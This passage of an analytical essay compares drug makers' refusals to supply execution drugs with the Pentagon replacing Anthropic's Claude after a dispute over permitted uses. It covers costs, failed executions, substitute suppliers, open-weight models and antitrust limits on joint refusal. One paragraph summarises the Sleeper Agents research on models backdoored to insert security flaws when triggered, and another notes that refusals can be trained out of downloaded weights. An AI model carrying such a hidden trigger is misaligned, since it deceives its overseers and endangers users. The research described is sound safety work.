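Journalists have done somewhat better under public records laws. In *This State Is Spending More on Lethal Injections*, Blau (2026) describes suing Georgia for documents about the doctor who had replaced an earlier member of its execution team. A three-judge panel ruled in Blau's favour in 2022, and the state released some of the documents. These gave spending figures, which Georgia could disclose without naming anyone. Records cases in Nevada and Nebraska revealed the suppliers, but a law as broad as Indiana's is meant to prevent that.

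### What states pay

Execution drugs used to be cheap. Texas spent about $83 on the drugs for each execution when it used thiopental and almost $1,300 after it switched to pentobarbital in 2011. By 2016 California's prison department had a quote of $133,080 to $150,000 per execution from a compounding pharmacy, according to records that The Intercept reviewed. The department's public estimate was $4,193.

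Later purchases are hard to compare because states describe them differently. ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026) reports that the federal government and Tennessee both use a 5-gram dose of pentobarbital, so the table converts each purchase to doses of that size. This assumes that Arizona's vials held one gram each and Indiana's held 2.5 grams.

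| State | Date | Purchase | Cost of 5 grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2020 | 1,000 vials for $1.5 million | $7,500 |
| Indiana | February 2024 | 12 vials for $900,000 | $150,000 |
| Texas | September 2024 to February 2025 | 28 vials for more than $775,000 | About $97,000 |
| Indiana | April 2025 | 6 vials for $275,000 | About $92,000 |
| Indiana | Autumn 2025 | One dose for $100,000 | $100,000 |

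The Arizona figure comes from a Guardian investigation summarised in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Records Request Reveals Indiana Department of Corrections Spent $900,000*. Arizona may have paid less because it bought so much at once. Since then, Texas and Indiana have both paid about $100,000 or more for enough pentobarbital to kill one person. The two states may be using the same supplier, or sellers may have learned what a desperate buyer will pay, but the published records do not show which.

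States spend much of the money on drugs they never use. Indiana's governor, Mike Braun, said that $600,000 worth had expired, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Braun clarifies Indiana acquisition of execution drugs; reveals more than $1M spent*. The state burned some of its pentobarbital at one prison and poured some into cat litter at another. It has spent at least $1.275 million on drugs and carried out three executions, an average of about $425,000 each. Idaho has spent $200,000 since 2023 on drugs that all expired unused.

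Braun blamed the waste on a shelf life of about 90 days. But according to Indiana's log, the state executed Joseph Corcoran in December 2024 with vials it had bought almost ten months earlier, in February. A compounded drug would normally have expired well before then, while a manufactured one might not have. The state has said only that the drug for a later execution was manufactured, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state gave Corcoran an expired drug or Braun's explanation was wrong.

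Georgia has also paid more than $1.1 million since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic to at least one contractor who works on its lethal injections. It has executed one person in that time. Blau found that Oklahoma once paid a doctor $300 per execution and now pays $15,000.

Tennessee has spent nearly $1.2 million on lethal injection drugs since January 2023, according to records that The Tennessean obtained and the Death Penalty Information Center summarised in *Newly Obtained Records Reveal Tennessee Spent $1.2 Million for Lethal Injection Drugs* (2026). *Tennessee paid $1M for lethal injection drugs* (Sweeney, 2026) puts the figure at $1 million. Records that The Tennessean had requested earlier showed spending of nearly $600,000 from 2017 to 2025, so at least half of the new total was either spent after that count or missing from it.

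These prices are good evidence that manufacturers' controls make execution drugs scarce, since a hospital would never pay $100,000 for a dose of an old sedative. But they are weaker evidence that the controls stop executions. A state can afford a few hundred thousand dollars a year for something its leaders badly want, and high prices may tempt a seller who would not take the risk for $1,300.

### The failed execution of Christa Pike

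Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike on 30 September 2026. Pike, now 50, was 18 when she and her boyfriend tortured and killed a 19-year-old classmate, Colleen Slemmer, in 1995. A federal appeals court halted the execution that morning, the US Supreme Court reversed the decision, and the state went ahead in the evening.

Pike's lawyers Luke Ihnen and Stephen Ferrell described the attempt in their *Emergency Motion to Preserve Relevant Evidence* (2026), filed two days later. Staff used at least seven needles trying to reach a vein, and one came out bent at a right angle. They gave Pike two lethal doses of pentobarbital. She cried, breathed loudly and said her arm felt "like it's about to burst open". The attempt lasted more than two hours, and witnesses could still hear what sounded like snoring when officials told them to leave, according to News From The States' *Tennessee death row inmate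 Christa Pike receiving medical care after failed execution* (2026). Pike arrived at a hospital with burned and blistered arms and spent days on a ventilator.

The lawyers believe the needles were badly placed or Pike's veins burst, so that much of the pentobarbital, which is caustic enough to burn tissue, leaked into her arms. They had warned a court in January that her small veins could cause this. If they are right, the main fault lay with the people who inserted the needles, and a well-made drug from Pfizer might have failed too.

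But they cannot rule out a problem with the drug. Under the state's protocol, staff should have filled the syringes at 8 that morning, shortly before the court halted the execution. If staff used the same syringes that evening, the drug had sat in them for about 12 hours. Hale reported in *Tennessee prison officials won’t say if their lethal injection drugs are expired* that the state had also refused to say before earlier executions whether its drugs had expired. Tests on the leftover pentobarbital could show whether it was at full strength.

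In early October, Chancellor I'Ashea Myles, the judge in the case, ordered the state to preserve everything relevant in the execution room, including needles, IV lines and medical labels, according to Motycka's *Judge orders state to preserve Pike execution attempt evidence*. The order also let Pike's lawyers inspect and test any leftover drug. On 6 November the state's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, asked Myles to withdraw that permission.

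Skrmetti objected that an inspection could reveal the supplier, whose identity state law protects. An unnamed prison employee swore that anyone who handled the vials could identify the supplier, even with the labels partly blacked out. According to the employee, a different supplier broke off contact in 2024 after its name became public, and Tennessee would probably find no replacement if it lost the current one. The Associated Press' *Tennessee seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting drug* (2026) also quotes Ihnen, who said that naming the supplier "has never been the goal". The defence wants to know how the state mixed, moved and stored the drug, and whether it had expired.

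The affidavit gives Skrmetti a reason to keep the supplier's name from the public, but a weaker reason to prevent tests altogether. Myles could seal whatever would identify the supplier and send the vials to an independent laboratory, which could report the drug's strength and purity without naming anyone. The tests could not settle every question about storage, and the supplier might still leave if it does not trust a court to keep a secret. The motion was still pending on 12 November, according to Focal News' *Tennessee AG moves to block Christa Pike's lawyers* (2026).

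Governor Lee has postponed the other execution scheduled for this year and appointed a former federal prosecutor to find out what went wrong. Frank Strada, the head of the prison department, has announced his resignation. Lee has refused to reduce Pike's sentence unless a court requires it. She returned to prison on 9 October, and the state kept her in the infirmary, away from other prisoners. According to Focal News' *Tennessee Agrees to End Isolation for Christa Pike After Failed Execution* (2026), her lawyers said after an emergency hearing on 1 December that Tennessee had agreed to end the isolation. They also said that she is still in severe pain and may have nerve damage.

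## Whether a government can replace an AI lab that refuses

Death-penalty states spent years looking for new sellers of execution drugs, whereas the Department of War already had agreements with other AI suppliers. In July 2025 it made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

But the department used the other three labs' models only for unclassified work. Shortly before the break, a senior official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government applications (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*).

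### The companies that signed

xAI agreed to supply classified systems four days before the government cut Anthropic off, and OpenAI agreed within hours of it.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Where its products may run |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | xAI | Classified systems |
| 27 February | OpenAI | Classified networks |
| By the end of April | Google | Classified networks |
| 1 May | SpaceX (which now owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work |
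| 31 August | OpenAI, xAI | GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, alongside Google |

The May announcement made the choice of replacements look wider than it was. Some of the eight companies were still finalising their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Warren pointed out that Reflection, a start-up backed by the chip designer NVIDIA, had not yet publicly released a model. In June the department was testing models from only three companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

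### Seven months to remove Claude

Civilian agencies that used Claude as a chatbot could stop using it within days. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and by the end of that week its staff could no longer access the models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

Replacing Claude was harder for the military because Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System, which sorts intelligence and helps commanders find and rank targets. US forces were using the system in the war with Iran, and McNamee, relaying The Washington Post, reported that they would keep using Claude until the department could phase in a replacement. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to another model (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon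 Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Marine Corps moved sooner, with one of its colonels saying on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

The change was slow, according to Scientific American, because engineers have to remove Claude from each system separately and the new model must pass security reviews before it handles classified data. An expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Users also have to learn what mistakes the new model makes, since an analyst who knows which of Claude's summaries to double-check doesn't yet know which of ChatGPT's to check.

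On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)). On 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools (Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026)). The department had aimed to finish by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was in so many systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's story.

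Missouri needed only about two weeks to replace propofol with compounded pentobarbital. The department went seven months without Anthropic's cooperation, but this did less harm than its length suggests because the department always had a model to use. Anthropic could not switch off the copies on classified networks, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. A lab that hosted its own model and cut off access overnight would have put the military under far more pressure, and would also have confirmed the department's fear that a supplier might cut it off in the middle of a war.

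Michael says the military ended up better off. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael is not a neutral judge, since he had recommended excluding Anthropic, and the department has published no comparison. But he also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because any lab can fall behind. With several suppliers, the department will cope more easily if another lab refuses.

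### Agencies that still wanted Anthropic's models

While the department was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model. Two sources told Axios in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it, and one said others in the department were too (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for wider release. Civilian agencies asked the Office of Management and Budget whether they could use Mythos, and the office said it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

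In June, federal agencies were still asking for Mythos and for guidance on how to use it, which the White House had not given them (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

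The NSA's use of Mythos is better evidence of Anthropic's value than any praise from officials, because it undercut the government's case in court. The agency would have had little reason to use Mythos if a rival's model had been as good at finding security flaws. So the government could replace Anthropic for most work, but perhaps not for this task, at which Anthropic's newest model was strongest.

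One official's complaint to Vincent at a defence conference in September is weaker evidence. The official pays for Claude at home and said they can get as much done with it there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. But the official's reasons were about GenAI.mil, which can't connect to an email inbox and didn't let the official build AI agents. Claude might have been just as frustrating with the same restrictions.

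### Who took over Project Maven

Maven had already continued after losing one supplier. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and some resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would let the contract run out in March 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's work on Maven, and Forbes later found that Microsoft and Amazon had also received Maven subcontracts. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and Palantir later built Claude into that system.

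Google was fairly easy to replace. It said the software it was giving the Pentagon to recognise objects in drone footage was open-source, so other contractors could use it too. It also gave about nine months' notice. The protest may have slowed Maven for a while, but the programme still grew.

Google's refusal did not last. It removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025 and signed its agreement for classified work 14 months later. Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer have kept their restrictions for a decade or more, but they never had a large contract to win back.

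### The facial recognition pauses

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced limits on police access to their facial recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to US police departments and would not until Congress regulated it.

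The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, stopped using Rekognition. But few police forces had to change anything, because most bought from specialists such as Japan's NEC, France's Idemia and Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from the internet. When Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a faulty match, they were using software from the contractor DataWorks Plus, with algorithms from NEC and a smaller firm, Rank One Computing.

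None of those companies joined the pause. Clearview's chief executive said that searches on its system jumped by 26% the day after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The companies that left the market were household names with much other business to protect, whereas Clearview had little else to sell. Something similar may be happening in defence AI, where a company that sells only to the military has no civilian customers who might object. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that small defence start-ups began getting calls from generals and wealthy investors after Anthropic's exclusion.

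The pauses may have mattered more politically, by showing legislators that even the sellers wanted rules. Congress still passed no national law on police facial recognition, although some cities and states restricted it.

### Models that anyone can download

A government can also avoid needing a lab's consent by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, including on an isolated classified network. The developer has no order to review or account to close, and it may never learn who is using the model.

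Some developers of open-weight models forbid certain uses in their licences, but they have no practical way to enforce those terms against a government. Meta's licence for its Llama models used to ban military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on a Llama model anyway. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Days later it gave US defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama. An American developer that sued its own government for breaking such a licence could at best win damages. Many other open-weight models have licences that do not restrict military use at all.

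Training a model to refuse gives the developer little more control. Someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and researchers have repeatedly done this at low cost.

The department has shown some interest in open-source models. In May, Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" and said the new agreements covered it. There is little public evidence of what the military does with these models, and the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI that replaced Claude are closed.

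The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Removing Claude took the department longer, a little over seven months. But benchmarks do not measure how well a model handles classified intelligence, and six months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newer model.

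### How far the compounding comparison goes

Open-weight models, like compounding pharmacies, let a government avoid the manufacturer's contracts. A downloaded model is the better substitute in several ways. Prisons have to worry about whether each compounded batch is pure and strong enough, but every copy of a model is identical, so a government can test one and know what it has. Copies also cost almost nothing, while execution drugs have become very expensive. A pharmacist who receives hate mail might ask for the drug back, but a government that has downloaded a model doesn't depend on a supplier in this way.

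Running a large model is harder than injecting a drug, because it takes racks of specialised chips in a secure data centre. The department relies heavily on companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for its classified computing, and in theory they could refuse too. The department also needs engineers to connect the model to systems like Maven and to fix it when it fails. The model's developer owes the department no support and may keep its next model closed.

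A foreign model may also be hard to trust. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A Chinese developer could in principle hide something similar in a model, and the department's tests might not find the trigger. The department is therefore unlikely to let Kimi help choose targets, however well it scores. For military work, the gap to the best American model matters more than the gap to Kimi.

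### One refusal among several suppliers

A lab that refuses alone gives up the contract and, if its rivals are just as good, does very little to prevent the use it objects to. Makers of execution drugs faced the same problem until all 25 approved manufacturers had refused. They all refused partly because prisons bought so little that no manufacturer had much to gain by continuing to sell to them.

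Only a handful of labs make the most capable models, so fewer companies would have to refuse than with execution drugs. But each lab has much more to gain from supplying the government than a drug maker did, because a lab that replaced Anthropic could hope for large military contracts. The department seems to have understood this. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard.

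Even if every AI lab refused, the government could still use existing open-weight models. It might also use the Defense Production Act after all, since Hegseth could no longer say he had other vendors.

A lone refusal can still be worthwhile. A company may not want to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if someone else will do it. Anthropic's refusal also drew public attention to its rivals' terms, which may be why OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance three days after signing.

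No other lab is known to have refused the clause, though another company may have done so in private. Warren asked the department whether it had failed to reach agreement with anyone else. OpenAI came closest to matching Anthropic's limits, at least in its statements. On the day of the deadline its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines (Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026)). That night he announced OpenAI's deal and said it included bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI had accepted the clause, and its limit on weapons was narrower than Anthropic's.

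OpenAI was comfortable with the clause because its models already had so many built-in safeguards, people familiar with the matter told Semafor. Semafor's commentator argued that Anthropic could have avoided the fight by relying on built-in safeguards too, since the Pentagon did not seem to mind them. That advice looks worse now than it did in February, because in September the D.C. Circuit counted the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude among the reasons for excluding the company.

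### Could labs refuse together?

If the leading labs agreed on common limits, the department could not use competition between them to weaken those limits. But competitors who agree not to sell to a customer risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. A company acting alone is free to choose its customers, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919).

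The nearest precedent also involved a government customer. In 1983, about 100 lawyers whom the city of Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor people refused to take new cases until it raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that their boycott was political speech and that better pay would mean better representation. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal because its immediate aim was to raise the lawyers' pay.

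Labs that refused surveillance work would be giving up money, so they could argue that their case is closer to *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who wanted equal treatment. But those residents were customers, not competitors like the labs, and antitrust law is much stricter about agreements between competitors.

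A safety argument would probably not save the agreement either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. A judge might be more lenient towards a narrow agreement on two uses that left the labs competing on everything else, but a lab's lawyers would be reluctant to test that in court. The government would be both the customer and the prosecutor, and it can sue for three times its losses.

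Drug makers avoided this problem because they did not need to agree with each other. Reprieve approached them separately, and each adopted its own policy, often after seeing others do so. Labs could likewise publish their own limits and let rivals decide whether to follow. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that similar behaviour by competitors does not prove an agreement.

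If a campaigner carried promises between labs, each conditional on the other labs doing the same, a court could still treat them as an agreement. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had illegally agreed to restrict sales to discount warehouses, although the retailer Toys "R" Us had negotiated with each of them separately. Each toy maker had promised to restrict sales if its competitors did the same.

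Lobbying together is legally much safer for labs, because antitrust law generally does not apply to joint efforts to persuade Congress. They could ask for a law against mass surveillance with AI or against fully autonomous weapons. Such a law would bind the department whether it bought a model from any lab or downloaded one for free.

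## How states changed the method and the law

A state that could not buy its usual drug could still execute people with a different drug or by a method that used no drugs. It could also try to make the manufacturers' restrictions illegal.

### From pentobarbital to midazolam

Changing the drug was the quickest option. In March 2014 Oklahoma found that it could not get pentobarbital for two executions it had scheduled, so it postponed them by a month. State officials then took less than a week to choose midazolam as the replacement, according to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Glossip*.

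Florida was already using midazolam and had executed 11 people with it by June 2015. But three executions with the drug in other states went badly in 2014.

Associated Press' *Ohio Lawmakers Narrow Lethal Injection Bill* (2014) reports that Ohio wanted compounded pentobarbital for executions but could not get it. In January 2014 the state instead gave Dennis McGuire midazolam and hydromorphone, a combination no state had tried, and he gasped and snorted for 26 minutes. In July Arizona used the same two drugs on Joseph Wood, who kept breathing and moving for nearly two hours despite receiving 750 milligrams of midazolam.

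Oklahoma executed Clayton Lockett in April with midazolam, a paralytic and potassium chloride. The execution team spent nearly an hour looking for a vein, settled on one in his groin and covered the spot with a sheet. A doctor declared Lockett unconscious after 100 milligrams of midazolam, but he began to move and speak after the team had given him the paralytic and most of the potassium chloride. The doctor lifted the sheet and found that fluid had leaked into the tissue around the vein. Lockett died about 43 minutes after the first injection.

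A state investigation concluded that the failed IV line was the main problem. That may not be the whole explanation, because an autopsy found more than enough midazolam in Lockett's blood to make an average person unconscious. Oklahoma kept midazolam in its new protocol and raised the dose to 500 milligrams.

### What the Supreme Court accepted in *Glossip*

Four Oklahoma prisoners argued that no dose of midazolam would be high enough to produce full anaesthesia. Midazolam and barbiturates such as pentobarbital both strengthen the effect of GABA, a natural chemical that quietens nerve cells. At high doses a barbiturate also acts like GABA itself, so its effect keeps growing. Midazolam cannot do this, so above a certain dose, giving more has no further effect. The prisoners' expert, the anaesthesiologist David Lubarsky, testified that midazolam reaches this limit before it produces full anaesthesia.

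Oklahoma's expert, the pharmacologist Roswell Evans, agreed that there was a ceiling but said it applied only in the spinal cord. He thought 500 milligrams, at least 100 times a normal dose, would "paralyze the brain". The trial judge believed Evans, although Evans cited no research for this and nobody had tested such a dose on people.

The US Supreme Court upheld the judge's decision for two reasons, the first of which concerned the evidence on midazolam. The prisoners had to prove their case, and a higher court overturns a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the relevant question was the dose at which the ceiling began, and that the prisoners had little evidence about that. This is true, but no one could ethically run the experiment that would have supplied the evidence. Sotomayor pointed out that Oklahoma no longer defended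 Evans's spinal-cord theory. The majority accepted midazolam because the prisoners had not proved that it was inadequate, which is a weaker basis than good evidence that it works.

The prisoners also lost because of the drug shortage. To win, they had to identify a "known and available" method of execution with a substantially lower risk of pain. They suggested thiopental or pentobarbital, but the trial judge had found that Oklahoma could get neither, so their claim would have failed even if they had been right about midazolam. Sotomayor called the requirement to identify an alternative "wholly novel".

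Alito blamed the shortage on opponents of the death penalty, who had pressed Hospira and the Italian government over thiopental and then Lundbeck over pentobarbital. His account is incomplete. By his own dates, Hospira suspended US production of thiopental in 2009, before that pressure began. And Texas and Missouri were executing people with compounded pentobarbital while Oklahoma could find none. But secrecy laws hid those states' suppliers, so the prisoners could hardly show that any of these suppliers would sell to Oklahoma.

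Midazolam did not let Oklahoma return to regular executions. The majority said the state had used its new protocol to execute Charles Warner in January 2015. That October the public learned that Oklahoma had given him the wrong drug, potassium acetate instead of potassium chloride. The state did not execute anyone else until October 2021.

### Nitrogen

Alabama adopted execution by nitrogen, which requires no drugs or intravenous line. The prisoner breathes the gas through a mask and dies from lack of oxygen. The state legalised the method in March 2018 but did not publish a protocol until August 2023. On 25 January 2024, Kenneth Smith became the first person in the world to be executed this way.

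By then the state had another reason to abandon injections. In November 2022 it had called off an earlier attempt to execute Smith because staff could not insert the IV lines. Lain, in *Lethal Injection Then and Now*, points out that states have trouble finding skilled medical staff and usable veins as well as drugs. Nitrogen requires no IV line, so it solved problems that even an unlimited supply of pentobarbital would not have.

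Witnesses saw Smith shake and writhe for at least two minutes. Lain, who writes in support of abolition, calls the execution "horrific", while Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, called it "textbook". By the end of October 2025 Alabama had executed seven people with nitrogen. Louisiana, which had not executed anyone since 2010, legalised the method in March 2024 and used it a year later. Louisiana moved much faster than Alabama, partly because it could copy a protocol that had already survived court challenges.

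In March 2024 The Guardian reported that three of the largest US producers of medical-grade nitrogen, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson Gas, had barred the use of their products in executions. The bans had no visible effect, since Alabama carried out its second nitrogen execution that September.

Nitrogen is much harder to restrict than pentobarbital. It makes up 78% of the air, and anyone with the right equipment can separate it out. Welders, breweries and food packers buy it by the cylinder, without a prescription or DEA registration. A producer would have to check thousands of ordinary resellers to keep its gas from one prison, and even then the prison could buy another company's gas or a machine to make its own. The masks are also ordinary industrial equipment. Alabama used a type of respirator made for workers in places with unsafe air.

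### Firing squads and the electric chair

South Carolina authorised the firing squad because it could not get drugs for lethal injection, but it had obtained them by the time it first used a firing squad. The state's last execution before the shortage was in May 2011, and its drugs expired in 2013. In May 2021 legislators made the electric chair the default method and added the firing squad as an option. Prisoners sued, and the state's supreme court upheld both methods in July 2024. In the meantime legislators had passed a secrecy law, which helped the state buy pentobarbital in 2023. The state resumed executions in September 2024, using lethal injection. Brad Sigmon, the first prisoner it executed by firing squad, died in March 2025 after choosing that method over the other two.

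According to the US Department of Justice, South Carolina uses three shooters, all with live ammunition. In Utah, five officers fire at a target over the prisoner's heart, and one rifle holds blanks, so none of them knows whether they fired a live round.

In 2023, Idaho authorized the firing squad for executions when drugs were unavailable. In February 2024 the state had drugs, but staff called off Thomas Creech's execution after failing to find a usable vein. Legislators then made the firing squad the state's main method from 1 July 2026. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Department of Justice releases memo calling for expansion of federal death penalty* (2026) lists five states that allow the method, but only six of more than 1,660 US executions since 1977 have used it.

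Nine states allow electrocution. Tennessee electrocuted five men between November 2018 and February 2020, although it had drugs for lethal injection. The men could choose between the two methods, and several said they feared midazolam more than the electric chair.

Suppliers can do almost nothing to prevent executions by firing squad or electrocution. Prisons and police forces already own rifles and ammunition, and an old electric chair runs on mains power.

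Prisoners have also helped to make the legal case for the firing squad. Because *Glossip* requires them to name an alternative, some have proposed shooting as quicker and less painful than an injection, and the US Department of Justice cites their arguments in defending the method. It also relies on *Wilkerson v. Utah*, a Supreme Court decision from the 1870s that upheld the firing squad. The Death Penalty Information Center correctly objects that the Court has never judged the method by modern standards. But the objection may not succeed, because in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019) the Court mainly asked whether a method adds pain beyond what an available alternative would cause.

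### Ohio's attempt to void the contracts

Ohio considered overriding the manufacturers' contracts. Ohio General Assembly's *HB663* (2014), as introduced by two Republican legislators, would have voided any agreement that prohibited the sale of execution drugs to the state or was "designed to prevent" the state from getting them. The bill described companies that signed such contracts as "obstructing justice".

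The clause never became law. The Ohio General Assembly's *Substitute House Bill Number 663*, the version legislators passed in December 2014, does not contain it. According to the Associated Press, they removed it after doctors and Fresenius Kabi warned that the European Union would respond by stopping propofol exports. The same threat had made Missouri give up propofol a year earlier, but in Ohio it stopped the clause before any prison had used the drug.

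The legislature's non-partisan research staff warned that the clause might violate state and federal bans on laws that impair contracts, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Proposed Ohio lethal injection secrecy bill may be unconstitutional*.

Even if the clause had survived in court, it would not have forced anyone to sell. If a wholesaler had sold Hospira's potassium chloride to an Ohio prison, Hospira could not have enforced their contract in an Ohio court, but it could have stopped supplying that wholesaler. Akorn, which by then owned Nembutal, could still have rejected prisons' orders for it. The clause would have weakened controls that relied on wholesalers' promises, but done little against a manufacturer that reviewed every order.

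The remaining law was mostly about secrecy. It let a company ask the state to hide its name for 20 years after it stopped supplying drugs, and it barred licensing boards from punishing anyone who helped with an execution. The law covered only people and companies that took part within two years of its taking effect. Supporters hoped it would attract a compounding pharmacy, but Ohio was still using midazolam when it resumed executions in July 2017. The state executed three people before Governor Mike DeWine paused executions in 2019 over concerns about pain.

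### The federal order of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the attorney general to make sure that every death-penalty state had "a sufficient supply of drugs" for lethal injection. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the Death Penalty and Protecting Public Safety* (2025), does not specify how, and allows only "necessary and lawful action" within the money Congress has provided.

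The Justice Department could have shared its own pentobarbital, as 13 states had asked it to do with thiopental years earlier, or helped states find a manufacturer. It could also have tried to reopen imports, although the court order from *Cook* was an obstacle. Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, soon wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi for help getting drugs, according to *Ohio lawmakers push to revive executions through state budget bill* (2025).

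Fifteen months later, on 24 April 2026, the Justice Department announced the steps it had taken and planned to take to strengthen the death penalty. None was to supply drugs to states. States hide their suppliers, so the department may have helped a state privately. But Indiana was still paying very high prices in autumn 2025, and Tennessee still feared losing its supplier in November 2026, so neither state seems to have had a dependable federal source.

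The US Department of Justice went further with federal executions. Bondi lifted the federal moratorium in February 2025, and in the April announcement the department brought back the pentobarbital protocol and told the Bureau of Prisons to add other methods, including the firing squad. It gave the drug supply as one reason, writing that the change would allow executions "even if a specific drug is unavailable". It had already faced that problem in March 2011, when it announced that it could no longer buy thiopental, and it did not adopt a replacement until 2019.

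The new methods will not be available for every federal prisoner. Federal law requires the government to use a method that the sentencing state allows, or to follow another state's law if the sentencing state has no death penalty. When the report came out, only three men remained on federal death row. Dylann Roof was sentenced in South Carolina, which allows the firing squad, and Robert Bowers in Pennsylvania, which allows only injection. Dzhokhar Tsarnaev was sentenced in Massachusetts, which has no death penalty, so a court would have to choose another state's law for him. The department has asked Congress to let the attorney general use methods that the sentencing state does not authorise. It has also told the Bureau of Prisons to look into building another execution facility, which suggests the present one does not suit every method.

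### How long each change took

The table measures the time from a government's decision to adopt a drug or method to the first execution with it.

| Change | Decision | First execution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma to midazolam | March 2014 | April 2014 | About a month |
| Alabama to nitrogen | March 2018 | January 2024 | Nearly six years |
| Federal government to pentobarbital | July 2019 | July 2020 | About a year |
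| South Carolina to the firing squad | May 2021 | March 2025 | Nearly four years |
| Louisiana to nitrogen | March 2024 | March 2025 | About a year |

Oklahoma could change drugs within weeks because it kept the same room, staff and basic procedure. A new method usually needs a new law, a protocol and equipment, and then it has to survive lawsuits from prisoners. Those steps don't explain all of Alabama's delay in using nitrogen, because the state kept executing people by injection after it legalised nitrogen and so had little reason to hurry.

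A drug maker's restriction can stop executions only while the state needs its drug, so Pfizer's contracts no longer matter to a state once it can use rifles or nitrogen. But the US Department of Justice counted 13 states that allow only lethal injection, out of 27 that authorise the death penalty. In those 13 states, a shortage can still stop executions until the legislature allows another method. Legislators may hesitate to do that because a firing squad makes the violence obvious, and part of the appeal of lethal injection was how it looked. Lain found that its early advocates in several states had worried about the appearance of executions.

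For the Department of War, replacing Claude with ChatGPT was like a state changing its execution drug. Changing the method would mean using older software and human analysts instead of a large language model. The military planned air strikes that way for decades, so it could still choose targets even if every lab refused to supply it. Such a refusal might do more to limit mass surveillance, because no agency has enough analysts to read the messages of millions of Americans, although older software can already search them for names and match location records.

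## What the drug restrictions achieved and what they cost

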